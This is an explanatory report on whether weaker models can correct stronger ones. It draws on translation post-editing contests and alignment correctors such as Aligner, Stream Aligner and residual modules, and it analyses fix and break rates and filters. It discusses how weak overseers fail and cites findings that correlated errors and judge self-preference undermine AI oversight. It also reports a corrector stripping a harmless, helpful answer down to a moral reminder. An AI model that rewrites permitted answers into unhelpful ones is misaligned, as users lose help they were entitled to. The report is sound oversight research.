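Asking for fewer changes didn't solve the problem either. Phrase told OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini models to correct only errors, but the average score still fell in every language except Icelandic. SurreyPAI's second system was meant to replace only the marked words, but came last. Judging by its published figures, it made even more edits per word than the winner, which suggests the LLM was rewriting whole segments instead of filling the gaps.

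Icelandic was the exception, with seven of the eight systems improving the drafts. In the other five languages, only four of the 35 average scores from the seven systems below the winner were positive, and none was above +0.004. Lavie and colleagues connect the larger gains to weaker drafts, as in earlier rounds.

This explanation does not easily account for Japanese. In the main translation contest, the human reference ranked alone at the top for both Icelandic and Japanese, so the machines still had room to improve in both. Yet only the winning corrector raised the Japanese score, and by less than in any other language. Lavie and colleagues suggest that languages very different from English are harder to correct. The Japanese drafts may have contained plenty of errors that these correctors could not find or repair.

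### Does the corrector need newer technology than the generator?

Lavie and colleagues see the same pattern twice. Neural correctors improved statistical drafts but had trouble improving neural ones. The pattern repeated when LLM correctors improved neural drafts in 2024, then had difficulty with drafts by other LLMs in 2025. This could mean that a corrector helps only when its technology is a generation ahead of the system that wrote the draft, in which case weaker correctors would be unlikely to help.

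Two results don't fit that rule. In 2020, neural correctors gained more than 11 points on neural drafts, while in 2024 an LLM gained only 0.17 points on neural Tamil drafts. Newer technology in the corrector is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gain. Draft quality explains both results, since the 2020 drafts were poor and half of the Tamil ones were nearly perfect. In most other rounds, the effects of draft quality and newer technology are hard to separate because newer generators usually produce better drafts.

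This is slightly better news for weaker correctors, but the contests are limited evidence about them. Only the 2025 retranslation baseline shows how well a corrector could translate on its own, and that corrector was about equal to the generators. The successful correctors of 2020 also had thousands of human post-edits of the right kind of text, which the generator lacked.

Applying these results to alignment is again an inference. If the pattern carries over, a corrector that improves one language model's answers may do nothing for its successor's, or make them worse. Developers would then have to compare the corrected answers with the uncorrected ones each time they replaced the model.

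## Choosing a corrector that knows something the generator does not

A corrector that is worse than the generator at the whole task can still repair many of the generator's errors if it has information the generator lacked. In monolingual post-editing, an extreme case, the editor cannot read the source language and so could not translate a single sentence alone. But the editor has a full command of the target language and some knowledge of the world, both of which the statistical systems of the time lacked.

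### Editors who cannot read the source

Koehn (2010), in *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, had ten Edinburgh students who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese correct machine translations of eight short news stories. Judges compared each sentence with a professional translation and accepted it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning in context. They accepted 35% of the students' sentences from Arabic and 28% from Chinese. The standard was strict, since other professional translations of the same stories scored only 61% and 66%.

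Names were a severe problem. One draft turned the name Johndroe into "Strong zhuo", and students wrote "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo" because the English draft had no clue to the right name. Students also confused who was doing what. In one sports story, the next match, against Colombia, would probably be the last of the tournament for the US team and its goalkeeper, Keller. The draft had the right words in a jumbled order. One student wrote that it would be the final performance of both teams, while another worked out the correct meaning.

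Mitchell, Roturier and O'Brien (2013), in *Community-based post-editing of machine-translated content*, scored fluency separately from fidelity, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation keeps. Eight volunteers from a support forum for Norton security software, four German speakers and four French speakers, corrected machine translations of English forum posts. They could see the English text for some posts but not for others. The table gives the percentage of segments whose score rose and the percentage whose score fell.

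| Language | English text shown | Fluency, up / down | Comprehensibility, up / down | Fidelity, up / down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | No | 67 / 12 | 57 / 13 | 43 / 28 |
| German | Yes | 70 / 14 | 64 / 13 | 56 / 20 |
| French | No | 63 / 17 | 49 / 26 | 67 / 15 |
| French | Yes | 63 / 10 | 63 / 11 | 64 / 11 |

As one would expect, the editors working in German hardly needed the English to make a sentence fluent, but they needed it to get the meaning right. The French results fit this expectation less well, because seeing the English made little difference to fidelity. This was a small pilot study in which the two conditions used different posts, and the researchers rated the edits themselves, knowing which condition each came from.

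The German figure of 28% is also higher than any one editor's, since individual German editors lowered fidelity in 6% to 15% of segments over all their work. Mitchell and colleagues added the editors' scores together before counting, so one bad edit could probably lower the score of a segment that the other editors had left unchanged.

### A fluent repair that makes the meaning wrong

One forum user wrote "Thats what I was after", meaning "that's what I wanted". Mitchell and colleagues scored the machine's German translation and one editor's correction of it from 0 to 4 on each measure. The last row is a correct translation, for comparison.

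| | German | Meaning | Fluency | Comprehensibility | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine output | Das, was ich nach. | This, what I after | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Editor's repair | So dachte ich zumindest. | That's what I thought, at least | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct translation | Genau das habe ich gesucht. | That's exactly what I was looking for | | | |

The machine translated "after" literally and left out the verb. The editor could see that a verb was missing but not which one, and guessed "thought". The other three editors did not change the sentence.

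The total score rose from 2 to 8 out of 12, even though the edit removed the little meaning that had survived. The edit would not affect the fix rate or the break rate, because the sentence was unacceptable both before and after it. But the edit also hid the error, since a German reader would know that something had gone wrong in the machine output but would have no reason to suspect the repaired sentence.

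A weak model that polishes a stronger model's answers could do the same kind of harm by making a false or muddled claim more convincing without correcting it. This is an inference from translation, but it suggests that a corrector whose only advantage is good writing should leave a sentence alone, or flag it, when it cannot tell what the sentence was supposed to mean.

### What knowledge of the subject adds

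Two of the German editors rated their English 3 out of 5. One rated their knowledge of Norton products 2 and improved fidelity in 24% of segments, while the other rated theirs 4 and improved it in 51%. A third editor, who also rated their product knowledge 4 but claimed excellent English, improved it in 53%. Comparisons between single volunteers prove little, and the French editors' self-ratings did not predict their results. Still, someone who knows how the software works can often tell what a garbled instruction was meant to say.

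Schwartz (2014), in *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, tested this on a French scientific article about machine translation, with one domain expert who knew no French. The expert saw three systems' translations of each segment, could combine them freely, and recorded how confident they were in the result. The expert was confident in 209 of the 241 segments, and a bilingual judge found 202 of those completely correct.

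Most of the seven failures were minor, but one shows a limit of subject knowledge. The French sentence said that current techniques make it possible to produce translations of ever-increasing quality, while the edited English said only that the techniques "continue to improve". Knowing the subject helps an editor notice implausible sentences, so it is little help with an error like this one, which left a plausible and true statement about the field.

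The expert does not deserve all the credit for the 202 correct segments. Some of the raw translations were probably correct already, but nobody judged them, so the fix rate is unknown. French is also much closer to English than Arabic or Chinese is. The three drafts also provided information, since a passage that one system had mangled might be clear in another.

A larger experiment used editors with less expertise. In *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2014) divided 3,003 news sentences translated from Russian among eight editors. One of the eight then judged all the results against reference translations and passed 63.8% of them. Pass rates for individual editors ranged from 44.8% to 72.0%.

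The 72.0% was the score of the editor who also did the judging. When bilingual judges rated that editor's 950 sentences, they found the full meaning in 63%. Of the 684 sentences the editor had passed, they thought 168, about a quarter, had lost or distorted at least some of the meaning. So the monolingual judge, even with a reference translation, was more lenient than people who could read the Russian.

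These editors had two less obvious sources of information. The first was the Russian text, which the software displayed with lines linking each word to its English counterpart. Even an editor who couldn't understand the words could see that a phrase belonged inside a pair of quotation marks and move it back. The second was that some of the "Russian" articles were English articles that translators had put into Russian for the test. Schwartz later found that the judge had passed 71% of the sentences that began in English but only 57% of those that began in Russian. This may be because the sentences translated from English kept their English word order, which made the original wording easier for a native speaker to guess.

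### Past corrections and second translations

A program can get its extra information from a record of people's corrections to the generator's earlier output. For a long time, it was hard to study how large this record needs to be, because collections as big as *LangMark* are recent. *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* (2020) notes that collections of human corrections to neural translations usually had fewer than 25,000 examples. So when correctors failed to improve neural drafts, it was unclear whether the drafts were too good or the correctors had been trained on too few corrections.

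Researchers also had millions of artificial examples, but many of these paired a machine translation with an independent human translation instead of a correction of the machine's output. *Can Automatic Post-Editing Improve NMT?* therefore assembled 161,000 human-corrected English–German subtitles, more than six times as many examples as the usual collection. A neural corrector trained on them improved the output of a strong translation system built for subtitles. So the tiny gains on neural drafts in the 2018 and 2019 contests, where entrants had far fewer corrections to learn from, did not mean that good neural output could not be corrected.

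The number of examples a corrector needs varies, though. In the 2020 contest, with only 7,000 human corrections, ten of the eleven German runs beat the do-nothing baseline, probably because the generator had little or no training on Wikipedia articles, so even a few thousand corrections contained a lot that was new. A generator already trained on the kind of text it is translating leaves fewer and subtler errors, and a corrector presumably needs many more examples to learn them.

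The winner of that contest, a team from Huawei, had another advantage. Its corrector received a Google Translate translation of each sentence along with the English source and the draft, according to the 2020 findings by Chatterjee and colleagues. Huawei also started with a full translation model trained on news, then trained it on the 7,000 corrections. Its best German run finished 6.78 TER points ahead of the next team's.

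Google's translation may explain part of that lead, since it gave the corrector a second translation of the source from a system that would often make different mistakes. Schwartz's expert had the same kind of help. But a corrector built from a translation model and given Google's output may well have been better than the generator at the whole task. Huawei's win is therefore evidence that extra information helps a corrector, but only weak evidence that a weaker model can be a useful one.

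### Why not give the information to the generator?

When a glossary or a set of past corrections is useful, it is often right to give it to the generator and skip the corrector. In Zouhar and colleagues' benchmark, models that saw the rules before translating left only about a tenth of the cases for a corrector to work on.

Generators are also getting better at technical terms. WMT's introduction to its 2026 terminology task describes the previous year's systems as nearly perfect at using the required terms in single sentences. Whole documents were much harder, and systems had trouble combining accurate terms with good overall translation. A corrector that checks one sentence at a time against a glossary therefore has few errors left to find, but one that checks whether a 50-page contract uses the same term throughout might find many. It wouldn't need to translate, only to find each term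 and compare the generator's translations of it.

In several situations, the information has to go to a corrector. Chatterjee and colleagues mention that the generator may be a closed system that its users cannot change, and that a deeper analysis of the text may take too much computation to run during translation. Some information also doesn't exist until the output does, such as whether a program passes its tests. A generator can also fail to follow a rule it was given, and a separate check can catch the error.

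A developer who wants to justify a weaker corrector should therefore compare it both with doing nothing and with the same generator given the same information. Otherwise the developer may credit the glossary with an improvement that the generator could have made by itself.

### Whether the two models make the same mistakes

If the corrector is another model with no glossary or rule to draw on, its usefulness depends on whether it is right where the generator is wrong. Suppose the generator answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the corrector answers 700 correctly. Based on these accuracies alone, the corrector could be right on anywhere from none to all of the 100 questions the generator gets wrong.

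| Overlap between their errors | Generator's 100 errors that the corrector gets right | Generator's 900 right answers that the corrector gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The corrector makes every error the generator makes | 0 | 200 |
| Their errors are independent | 70 | 270 |
| They never make the same error | 100 | 300 |

In the top row, the corrector can't supply any of the answers the generator misses. Even in the bottom row, which looks best for correction, the two models disagree on 400 questions, and the generator is right on 300 of them. If the corrector overrules the generator every time they disagree, accuracy falls to 70% in all three cases. A corrector that makes different errors can contribute something, but it still needs a way to tell when its answer is better. A glossary provides this because it specifies which of two terms is right.

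Raw agreement is a poor measure of overlap because two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they share no errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that corrects for the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracies and accounts for the probabilities they give to each answer.

Using this measure, the researchers found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Training models to follow instructions made the trend stronger. They also found that language models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. When a strong model learned from a weaker one's labels, it gained more if the two had complementary knowledge. Unlike the translation studies, this is direct evidence about AI oversight, though it comes from models that are now old.

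Much of the difference between a weak model and a strong one consists of the weak model's additional mistakes, which do not help it correct the strong one. Being less like the generator therefore does not by itself make a weaker model a better overseer. A program that guesses at random, for example, makes errors unrelated to the generator's, but it would be a terrible corrector. The choice of corrector should depend on its accuracy on the outputs that the generator gets wrong, which a general similarity score does not measure.

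A model from another company can still make the same errors. The leading translation systems all rendered the record-holding nurses as female, presumably because they had learned from similar texts.

Errors can also become correlated through the draft. Koehn's students had learned English separately from the translation system, but the draft was almost their only evidence about the source, so they couldn't recover a name it had lost. By the same reasoning, a model that checks another model's summary without seeing the original document can't be expected to notice an omission, however different its training. It could find little besides contradictions and clumsy wording. This is again an inference, but the remedy is easy, since the checker can usually be given the document too.

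### A test for a candidate corrector

Before choosing a weaker corrector, a developer should be able to name the kind of error it is meant to fix and the information that exposes that error. "Bad translations" and "dishonest answers" are too broad, because no single piece of information exposes every error in either category. The table gives narrower examples. The last two rows apply the idea to language models' answers and are suggestions, not results from the studies above.

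| Error | Information that exposes it | Possible corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order | Knowledge of the target language | A monolingual editor |
| Wrong technical term | A glossary, or knowledge of the subject | A domain expert, or a program that looks up terms |
| Omitted clause | The source text | A bilingual editor |
| Misheard word in a transcript | The recording | A model that can process speech |
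| Invented reference | A library catalogue | A small model that can search it |
| False report that a program passed its tests | The record of the commands that were run | A program that reads the record |

The next step is to test whether the corrector uses the information. The developer can run it on the same mix of faulty and acceptable outputs twice, once with the information and once without it, keeping the instructions the same. If the information neither raises the fix rate nor lowers the break rate, it isn't improving the corrections. The speech experiment by Kudryavtsev and colleagues used nearly this design.

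Even when a developer cannot name any information that the corrector has and the generator lacked, the corrector might still help if the error is easier to notice than to avoid, as a slip in a long calculation can be. But a developer counting on this should measure how often the corrector fixes that kind of error, because its performance on the whole task gives no reason to expect a high fix rate.

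## Training a small model to correct a larger one

The alignment method closest to automatic post-editing is Aligner. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small models to rewrite answers and applied each one to the output of eleven generators, including GPT-4. Like an APE system, the corrector learns from triplets, here a question, an answer and a corrected answer. Because it works only with text, it can correct the output of any generator, even one available only through an online service.

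### Data, objective and inference

Ji and colleagues collected 27,000 questions, many of them from datasets meant to make models safer. Open models such as Alpaca, Vicuna and Llama 2 answered them, and 57,000 question-answer pairs remained after filtering. GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest. They left answers that already met the written principles unchanged. The human annotators, who wrote about 27% of the corrections, first wrote a harmless answer, then a final one that was also helpful.

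The small correctors therefore learned from people and from much stronger models. This training gives them information that Alpaca lacks, but less that would be new to GPT-4, which wrote some of the corrections they learned from.

For a question q, an original answer o and a correction c, let μ(c | q, o) be the probability that the corrector writes c. Training minimises

−E[log μ(c | q, o)],

averaged over the triplets. This is the ordinary way to train a language model on example answers, except that the original answer is part of the input.

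Ji and colleagues justify the objective by looking at the generator and corrector together. If π(o | q) is the probability that the generator writes o, the probability that the pair ends up with c is a sum over every answer the generator might give:

π′(c | q) = Σₖ μ(c | q, oₖ) π(oₖ | q) ≥ μ(c | q, o) π(o | q).

The inequality holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking negative logarithms,

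−log π′(c | q) ≤ −log μ(c | q, o) − log π(o | q).

Training the corrector reduces only the first term on the right, which lowers an upper bound on the loss of the whole system. The bound is useful only if the generator is fairly likely to write o. The training answers came from weaker open models, and GPT-4 would almost never write the same text, so for GPT-4 the last term is very large and the bound is too loose to guarantee much. Only experiments can show whether the corrector works on a generator whose answers it wasn't trained on.

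At inference, the corrector reads the question and the generator's finished answer, then writes a complete new version. It has no separate way to approve an answer, so leaving one unchanged means copying it word for word.

### Learning to copy

For this reason, Ji and colleagues first train the corrector to copy the original answer, as a warm-up, and then train it on corrections. They tried warm-up sets of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the training data and found that the warm-up improved the final corrector. They put the best amount at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, although their largest warm-up set, half of their 50,000 triplets, would have had only 25,000. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, build a similar default into the network by adding a layer that at first passes its input on unchanged.

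APE systems also train on unchanged texts. When a post-edit is identical to the draft, a professional has read the draft and found nothing to fix, so the system can learn from the example when to copy. The warm-up, by contrast, uses the original answer as the target apparently without regard to its quality, so the model learns how to copy but not when. The second phase includes a closer equivalent of unchanged post-edits, since some of its training answers already met the principles.

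The corrector learns to vary how much it changes. Ji and colleagues found that its early layers largely determine how much it corrects, and that they could shift its output from copying to heavy rewriting by adjusting one direction in its internal activity. However, this doesn't show that the answers it copies are the correct ones.

### Results for eleven generators

GPT-4 compared each original answer with the corrected one, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and crowdworkers checked its judgments. The score is the corrected answer's wins minus its losses, divided by the total number of comparisons, including ties. The table shows the average of the scores on two test sets, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, each with 700 prompts, mostly on harmful subjects. The column headings give the corrector's size in billions of parameters.

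| Generator | Helpfulness, 2B | 7B | 13B | Harmlessness, 2B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +10% | +17% | +30% | +29% | +27% | +23% |
| GPT-3.5 | +3% | +9% | +11% | +6% | +8% | +9% |
| Claude 2 | +43% | +64% | +48% | +15% | +36% | +29% |
| Beaver-7B | +9% | +15% | +11% | +10% | +9% | +15% |
| Alpaca-7B | +14% | +37% | +6% | +55% | +59% | +65% |
| Vicuna-7B | +17% | +19% | +19% | +21% | +23% | +28% |
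| Vicuna-13B | +18% | +30% | +31% | +16% | +18% | +23% |
| Vicuna-33B | +26% | +25% | +20% | +43% | +45% | +48% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +18% | +7% | +13% | +17% | +15% | +18% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | +19% | +18% | +24% | +20% | +19% | +23% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +20% | −1% | +8% | +6% | +3% | +5% |

Harmlessness improved in every case. Helpfulness fell in three of the 66 separate comparisons behind the table, all with the 7B corrector on HarmfulQA: by 6.6% for Llama2-70B-Chat, 5.7% for Llama2-7B-Chat and 1.0% for Vicuna-33B. (The much larger average of 68.9% for helpfulness in the paper's abstract comes from two other tests, of empathetic replies and dialogue summaries.)

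Harmlessness gains depend more on how much there was to fix than on how strong the generator is. Alpaca, which had no safety training, gained most, and Llama2-70B-Chat, which had a lot of it, gained least. GPT-4 gained much more than the weaker GPT-3.5, but some of GPT-4's answers were one-line refusals, to which the corrector added an explanation and some advice.

Added text may also explain part of the helpfulness gains. Correction more than tripled the average length of Claude 2's answers, which had the largest gains, but shortened Llama2-70B-Chat's by about a quarter. GPT-4, the judge, may have scored answers higher for being longer. However, people gave similar scores in a blind comparison of the 2B corrector's answers with the originals. For GPT-4's answers, their scores showed gains of 14.0% for helpfulness and 25.4% for harmlessness, while GPT-4's scores showed gains of 12.5% and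 29.2%.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary requests. On AlpacaEval, a general test that adjusts for answer length, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. This is the paper's best result for a corrector that was almost certainly much weaker than its generator.

Ji and colleagues also tested having the generator revise its own answers, which avoids training a separate corrector. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%. The 7B corrector improved the helpfulness of GPT-4's answers less (17.5%) but their harmlessness more (26.9%).

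### What the win rates hide

On BeaverTails, the 7B corrector's helpfulness score for GPT-4 was +18.6%, or 130 more wins than losses in 700 comparisons. Ji and colleagues don't publish the separate counts for this result, so the corrector could have improved 130 answers and harmed none, or improved 415 and made 285 worse. They do publish them for a comparison of corrected answers from Llama2-7B-Chat with raw ones from Llama2-13B-Chat, where a score of +9.2% came from 354 wins, 55 ties and 290 losses.

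Even full counts would not give the break rate, because an answer can get worse and still be acceptable.

One of the paper's examples shows how a corrector might spoil an answer. A user asked for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggested telling the person that they have an interesting perspective, and added a reminder to be kind. The 7B corrector removed the suggestion and kept the reminder. Ji and colleagues present this as an improvement, but GPT-4's answer was hardly dangerous, and the corrected one no longer answers the question.

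### An earlier corrector with measurable fix and break rates

Before Aligner, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) had already trained a separate corrector and attached it to a larger model in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, using no human-written corrections. They had the generator produce several outputs for each prompt, scored them automatically, and paired worse outputs with better ones. For maths problems, the generator wrote a short program, and the score was 1 if the program gave the right answer and 0 if not.

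The chance of choosing a pair for training is proportional to

exp(α × improvement + β × similarity),

where α and β are weights that the developer sets. Training therefore favours pairs in which the better output is also close to the worse one, which encourages small edits. The corrector's own outputs then join the pool, and the process repeats.

Every pair leads from a worse output to a better one, so the corrector is never trained to leave a right answer alone. Welleck and colleagues report accuracy both when the corrector rewrites every answer and when it rewrites only the wrong ones. In the second case it can't make a right answer wrong, so the difference between the two accuracies is the accuracy lost by rewriting right answers. The generator and the corrector were both versions of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies.

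| Problems | Generator alone | Correcting everything | Correcting only wrong answers | f | b | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| Four arithmetic sets | 49.0% | 73.5% | 78.2% | 57% | 10% | 86% |
| GSM8K | 8.6% | 21.3% | 24.2% | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On GSM8K, the corrector changed more than a third of the generator's correct answers to incorrect ones. It still helped overall because the generator had produced so few correct answers.

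Welleck and colleagues then applied the same small corrector to the output of GPT-3 Instruct, a model of roughly 175 billion parameters. On the four arithmetic sets, GPT-Neo alone had an accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 84.9% for GPT-3 Instruct, so the corrector was weaker at the task as well as smaller. Adding the corrector raised GPT-3 Instruct's accuracy to 90.9%, repairing about 40% of its errors. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 45.0%.

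These are real repairs by a much weaker model, but the experimenters used the answer key to send it only the wrong answers, and a deployed corrector has no answer key. If the corrector had been given every answer and had broken GPT-3 Instruct's right answers as often as it broke GPT-Neo's, the broken answers would have lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the arithmetic sets and 13 on GSM8K, more than the 6 and 8 points that the repairs gained. This estimate is rough because the rate at which a corrector breaks right answers changes with the model that generated them.

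Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) applied small correctors to translation, among other tasks, in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*. Their 250-million-parameter model rewrote English–German translations by a model more than ten times its size. The corrector could take several candidate translations as input, which gave it some of the advantages of a system that chooses among candidates.

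### Correcting conduct and correcting reasoning

Welleck and colleagues trained a corrector without reference answers to remove toxic language. The corrector, built on GPT-2 Large, rewrote every output, and the measured toxicity of GPT-3 Instruct's text fell from 0.275 to 0.023. It did about equally well on two other generators. The corrector was trained and tested with the same scoring service, which could exaggerate the improvement, but the fall is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

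Conduct is probably easier to correct than maths because many outputs are acceptable. Almost any polite sentence is free of toxic language, and a stock refusal is a tolerable reply to many dangerous requests. A corrector can therefore repair the output without knowing much about the subject. To correct a maths solution, it has to find the mistake and then the one right answer.

The Aligner results fit this explanation. Averaged over all eleven generators, the harmlessness gain was 22% with the 2B corrector and 26% with the 13B one, so a much larger corrector added little. For dialogue summaries, which require understanding the text, the larger corrector raised the gain from 36% to 60%.

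The contrast is clearest for GPT-4. The 7B corrector improved GPT-4's harmlessness score by 27%, but its score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, by only 0.1%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, GPT-4's score fell with all three correctors, by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2%. Ji and colleagues conclude that Aligner doesn't add false information. The losses are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the correctors made GPT-4 more truthful. Alpaca's TruthfulQA score rose by between 10% and 17%, presumably because the correctors had better information than Alpaca.

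Some weaker generators also improved on MATH, with Llama2-7B-Chat gaining as much as 12.8%. But where few answers were correct, the evaluators compared the quality of the solution steps instead, so some of these gains may not reflect better accuracy.

Some bad conduct is hard to correct, however. A wrong drug dose or a hidden flaw in a program can be as harmful as an insult, but a corrector needs the relevant knowledge to notice it. A small corrector that removes openly harmful text may therefore be useless against a capable model's subtler harms. This is an inference, since neither Ji and colleagues nor Welleck and colleagues tested such harms separately.

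### Leaving more of the work to the generator

Aligner writes the final answer itself, which limits the result to what a small model can write or copy. Two later methods give the generator a larger role.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji et al., 2025) corrects one sentence at a time. The generator writes a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the generator continues from the result. Each training example contains a question, a partial answer, and the original and corrected versions of the next sentence. GPT-4 and two large open models wrote the corrections under the instruction "Rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

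A 2B corrector raised Llama2-70B-Chat's helpfulness score by up to 41.2% and its harmlessness score by up to 36.0%, depending on how many sentences it corrected. Beyond a certain number, helpfulness declined because the answers became too long, while harmlessness kept rising.

Lou and colleagues also report improvements in maths, where an 8B corrector raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy by 3.5 points. A 70B corrector added 3.6 points after the same number of rounds, so the corrector's size hardly mattered. They explain that the generator still does most of the reasoning and needs only occasional guidance. That is plausible, and it would make reasoning a more promising target for weak correctors than the Aligner results suggest. But size did matter when the generator was the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct, where an 8B corrector added 11.3 points and a 2B corrector added 6.1. Feeding corrections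 back is also risky because the generator may build the rest of its solution on a bad correction.

Residual alignment modules go further and do not write any text of their own. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models*, define the probability of an aligned answer y to a question x as

P(y | x) ∝ P_generator(y | x) × P_module(y | x).

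At each step, the generator proposes several possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the small module reweights them before the system draws one at random. The module therefore can't introduce a token that the generator didn't propose. If the module's scores differ too much from the generator's, the system ignores the module for that token. Developers need access to the generator's token probabilities, and the two models must share a vocabulary.

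Liu and colleagues compared their module with an Aligner that they trained themselves. The table gives length-adjusted win rates, judged by GPT-4, against the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The SFT generators were trained on example answers. The DPO generators were also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, which made them stronger. The small model has 1 billion parameters for Llama and 3 billion for Qwen, and the version that answered alone was trained with DPO.

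| Generator | Measure | Generator alone | Small model alone | With Aligner | With residual module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | Helpfulness | 58.6% | 56.1% | 50.5% | 61.1% |
| Llama 8B, DPO | Helpfulness | 68.0% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 14B, SFT | Helpfulness | 61.5% | 62.8% | 60.4% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 14B, DPO | Helpfulness | 74.5% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 75.4% |
| Llama 8B, SFT | Harmlessness | 65.3% | 60.4% | 48.9% | 66.7% |
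| Llama 8B, DPO | Harmlessness | 73.1% | 60.4% | 70.1% | 79.9% |
| Qwen 14B, SFT | Harmlessness | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen 14B, DPO | Harmlessness | 71.4% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74.8% |

Aligner made all eight results worse, and helpfulness fell most when the generator was strong. The corrected answers of the two DPO generators were about as helpful as the small model's own answers, as one would expect if the corrector made little use of the original and mostly wrote its own answer. The large drop in harmlessness for the first Llama generator is less certain, because a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, put it at under 2 points.

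Liu and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The original answer in each training pair was one that people had rejected, but in use the corrector received whatever the generator wrote, which was often good. Unlike Ji and colleagues' main dataset, these pairs also included no answers left unchanged, so Liu and colleagues did not test the full Aligner recipe. Ji and colleagues did get good results from similar pairs, but their generator was Alpaca, and a corrector that treats every answer as bad does less harm when most answers are bad.

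The residual module improved all eight results, by 0.9 to 6.9 points. With about 300 test prompts, the smallest gains could easily be chance.

### How often correctors rewrite good answers

The closest published measure to a copy rate comes from an IBM group. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested correctors trained to return safe answers unchanged. If a corrector's output overlapped too little with the original answer, they counted the corrector as having treated that answer as harmful.

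One of these correctors, ethical-aligner, caught up to 98.7% of the harmful answers, but its precision fell to 17.5% on one test set, where more than four-fifths of the answers it rewrote heavily had been safe. Other models' scores imply that only about 17% of the answers in that set were harmful, so ethical-aligner did no better there than a program that rewrites everything. Some of the safe answers may still have been good after the rewrite, so these figures don't give a break rate.

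Azmat and colleagues also trained a 2B corrector to classify an answer as harmful or safe before rewriting it. On the same set, it caught 78% of harmful answers, and its published scores imply a precision of about 91%. It missed more harmful answers but left nearly all the safe ones unchanged.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) uses separate components to detect harm and correct it. A router sorts each answer into one of six kinds of harm or none. If it finds no harm, the system can return the original answer without a model having to reproduce it. Otherwise, the router passes the answer to a corrector trained for that kind of harm. The router and correctors are small add-ons to the generator, so they take little compute to run but require access to its weights.

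The router worked well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 80%. The case for training the correctors is weaker. When the researchers simply prompted the same Granite models, without the add-ons, to correct the harm, the models did about as well in comparisons with the original answers. Campbell and colleagues warn that correcting for a single kind of harm may neglect other qualities, such as whether the reply still fits the question.

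Their training data may make this worse. Each pair consists of an unsafe answer and a separate safe answer to the same prompt, whereas in post-editing the target is an edited version of the original.

None of these studies used a generator close to the best models of late 2026. The strongest models Ji and colleagues corrected were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, and Campbell and colleagues trained their correctors on harmful answers from older datasets. Newer models presumably give fewer openly harmful answers, so small correctors would find fewer of the faults they repair best.

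## Finding the outputs that need correction

A filter limits the damage a corrector does to good outputs by sending it only the outputs that look faulty and leaving the rest unchanged. In translation, a quality estimation (QE) system can serve as the filter, either by judging the whole output or by marking error spans, the words that seem wrong.

### How a filter changes the calculation

Let t be the share of faulty outputs that the filter flags, and q the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. The corrector can now fix only the faults that the filter catches and break only the good outputs that it wrongly flags, so

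gain = (1 − a)tf − aqb.

Here f and b are the corrector's rates on flagged outputs, which may differ from its rates on all outputs.

Suppose the corrector from the earlier example (f = 0.3, b = 0.1) works with a generator that has an accuracy of 0.95 and a filter that catches 60% of the faults (t = 0.6) and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs (q = 0.05). The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs.

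| | Faulty outputs sent to the corrector | Good outputs sent to the corrector | Fixed | Broken | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 9,500 | 150 | 950 | −8.0 |
| Filter, b = 0.1 | 300 | 475 | 90 | 48 | +0.4 |
| Filter, b = 0.5 on wrongly flagged outputs | 300 | 475 | 90 | 238 | −1.5 |

The filter helps by giving the corrector a worse set of outputs. This corrector's break-even accuracy is 75%. It does harm without the filter, when 95% of the outputs it receives are good, but helps a little when the filter lowers that share to 61%. In the last row, the corrector breaks half of the good outputs it receives, which lowers its break-even accuracy to 37.5%, so it does harm even with the filter.

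A better generator can make the same filter useless. Correction pays only if

t/q > ab/((1 − a)f).

With b = 0.1, the right-hand side is 6.3 when the generator's accuracy is 0.95 and 33 when it is 0.99. The filter in the example has a ratio of 12, so it stops helping once the generator's accuracy passes about 97%.

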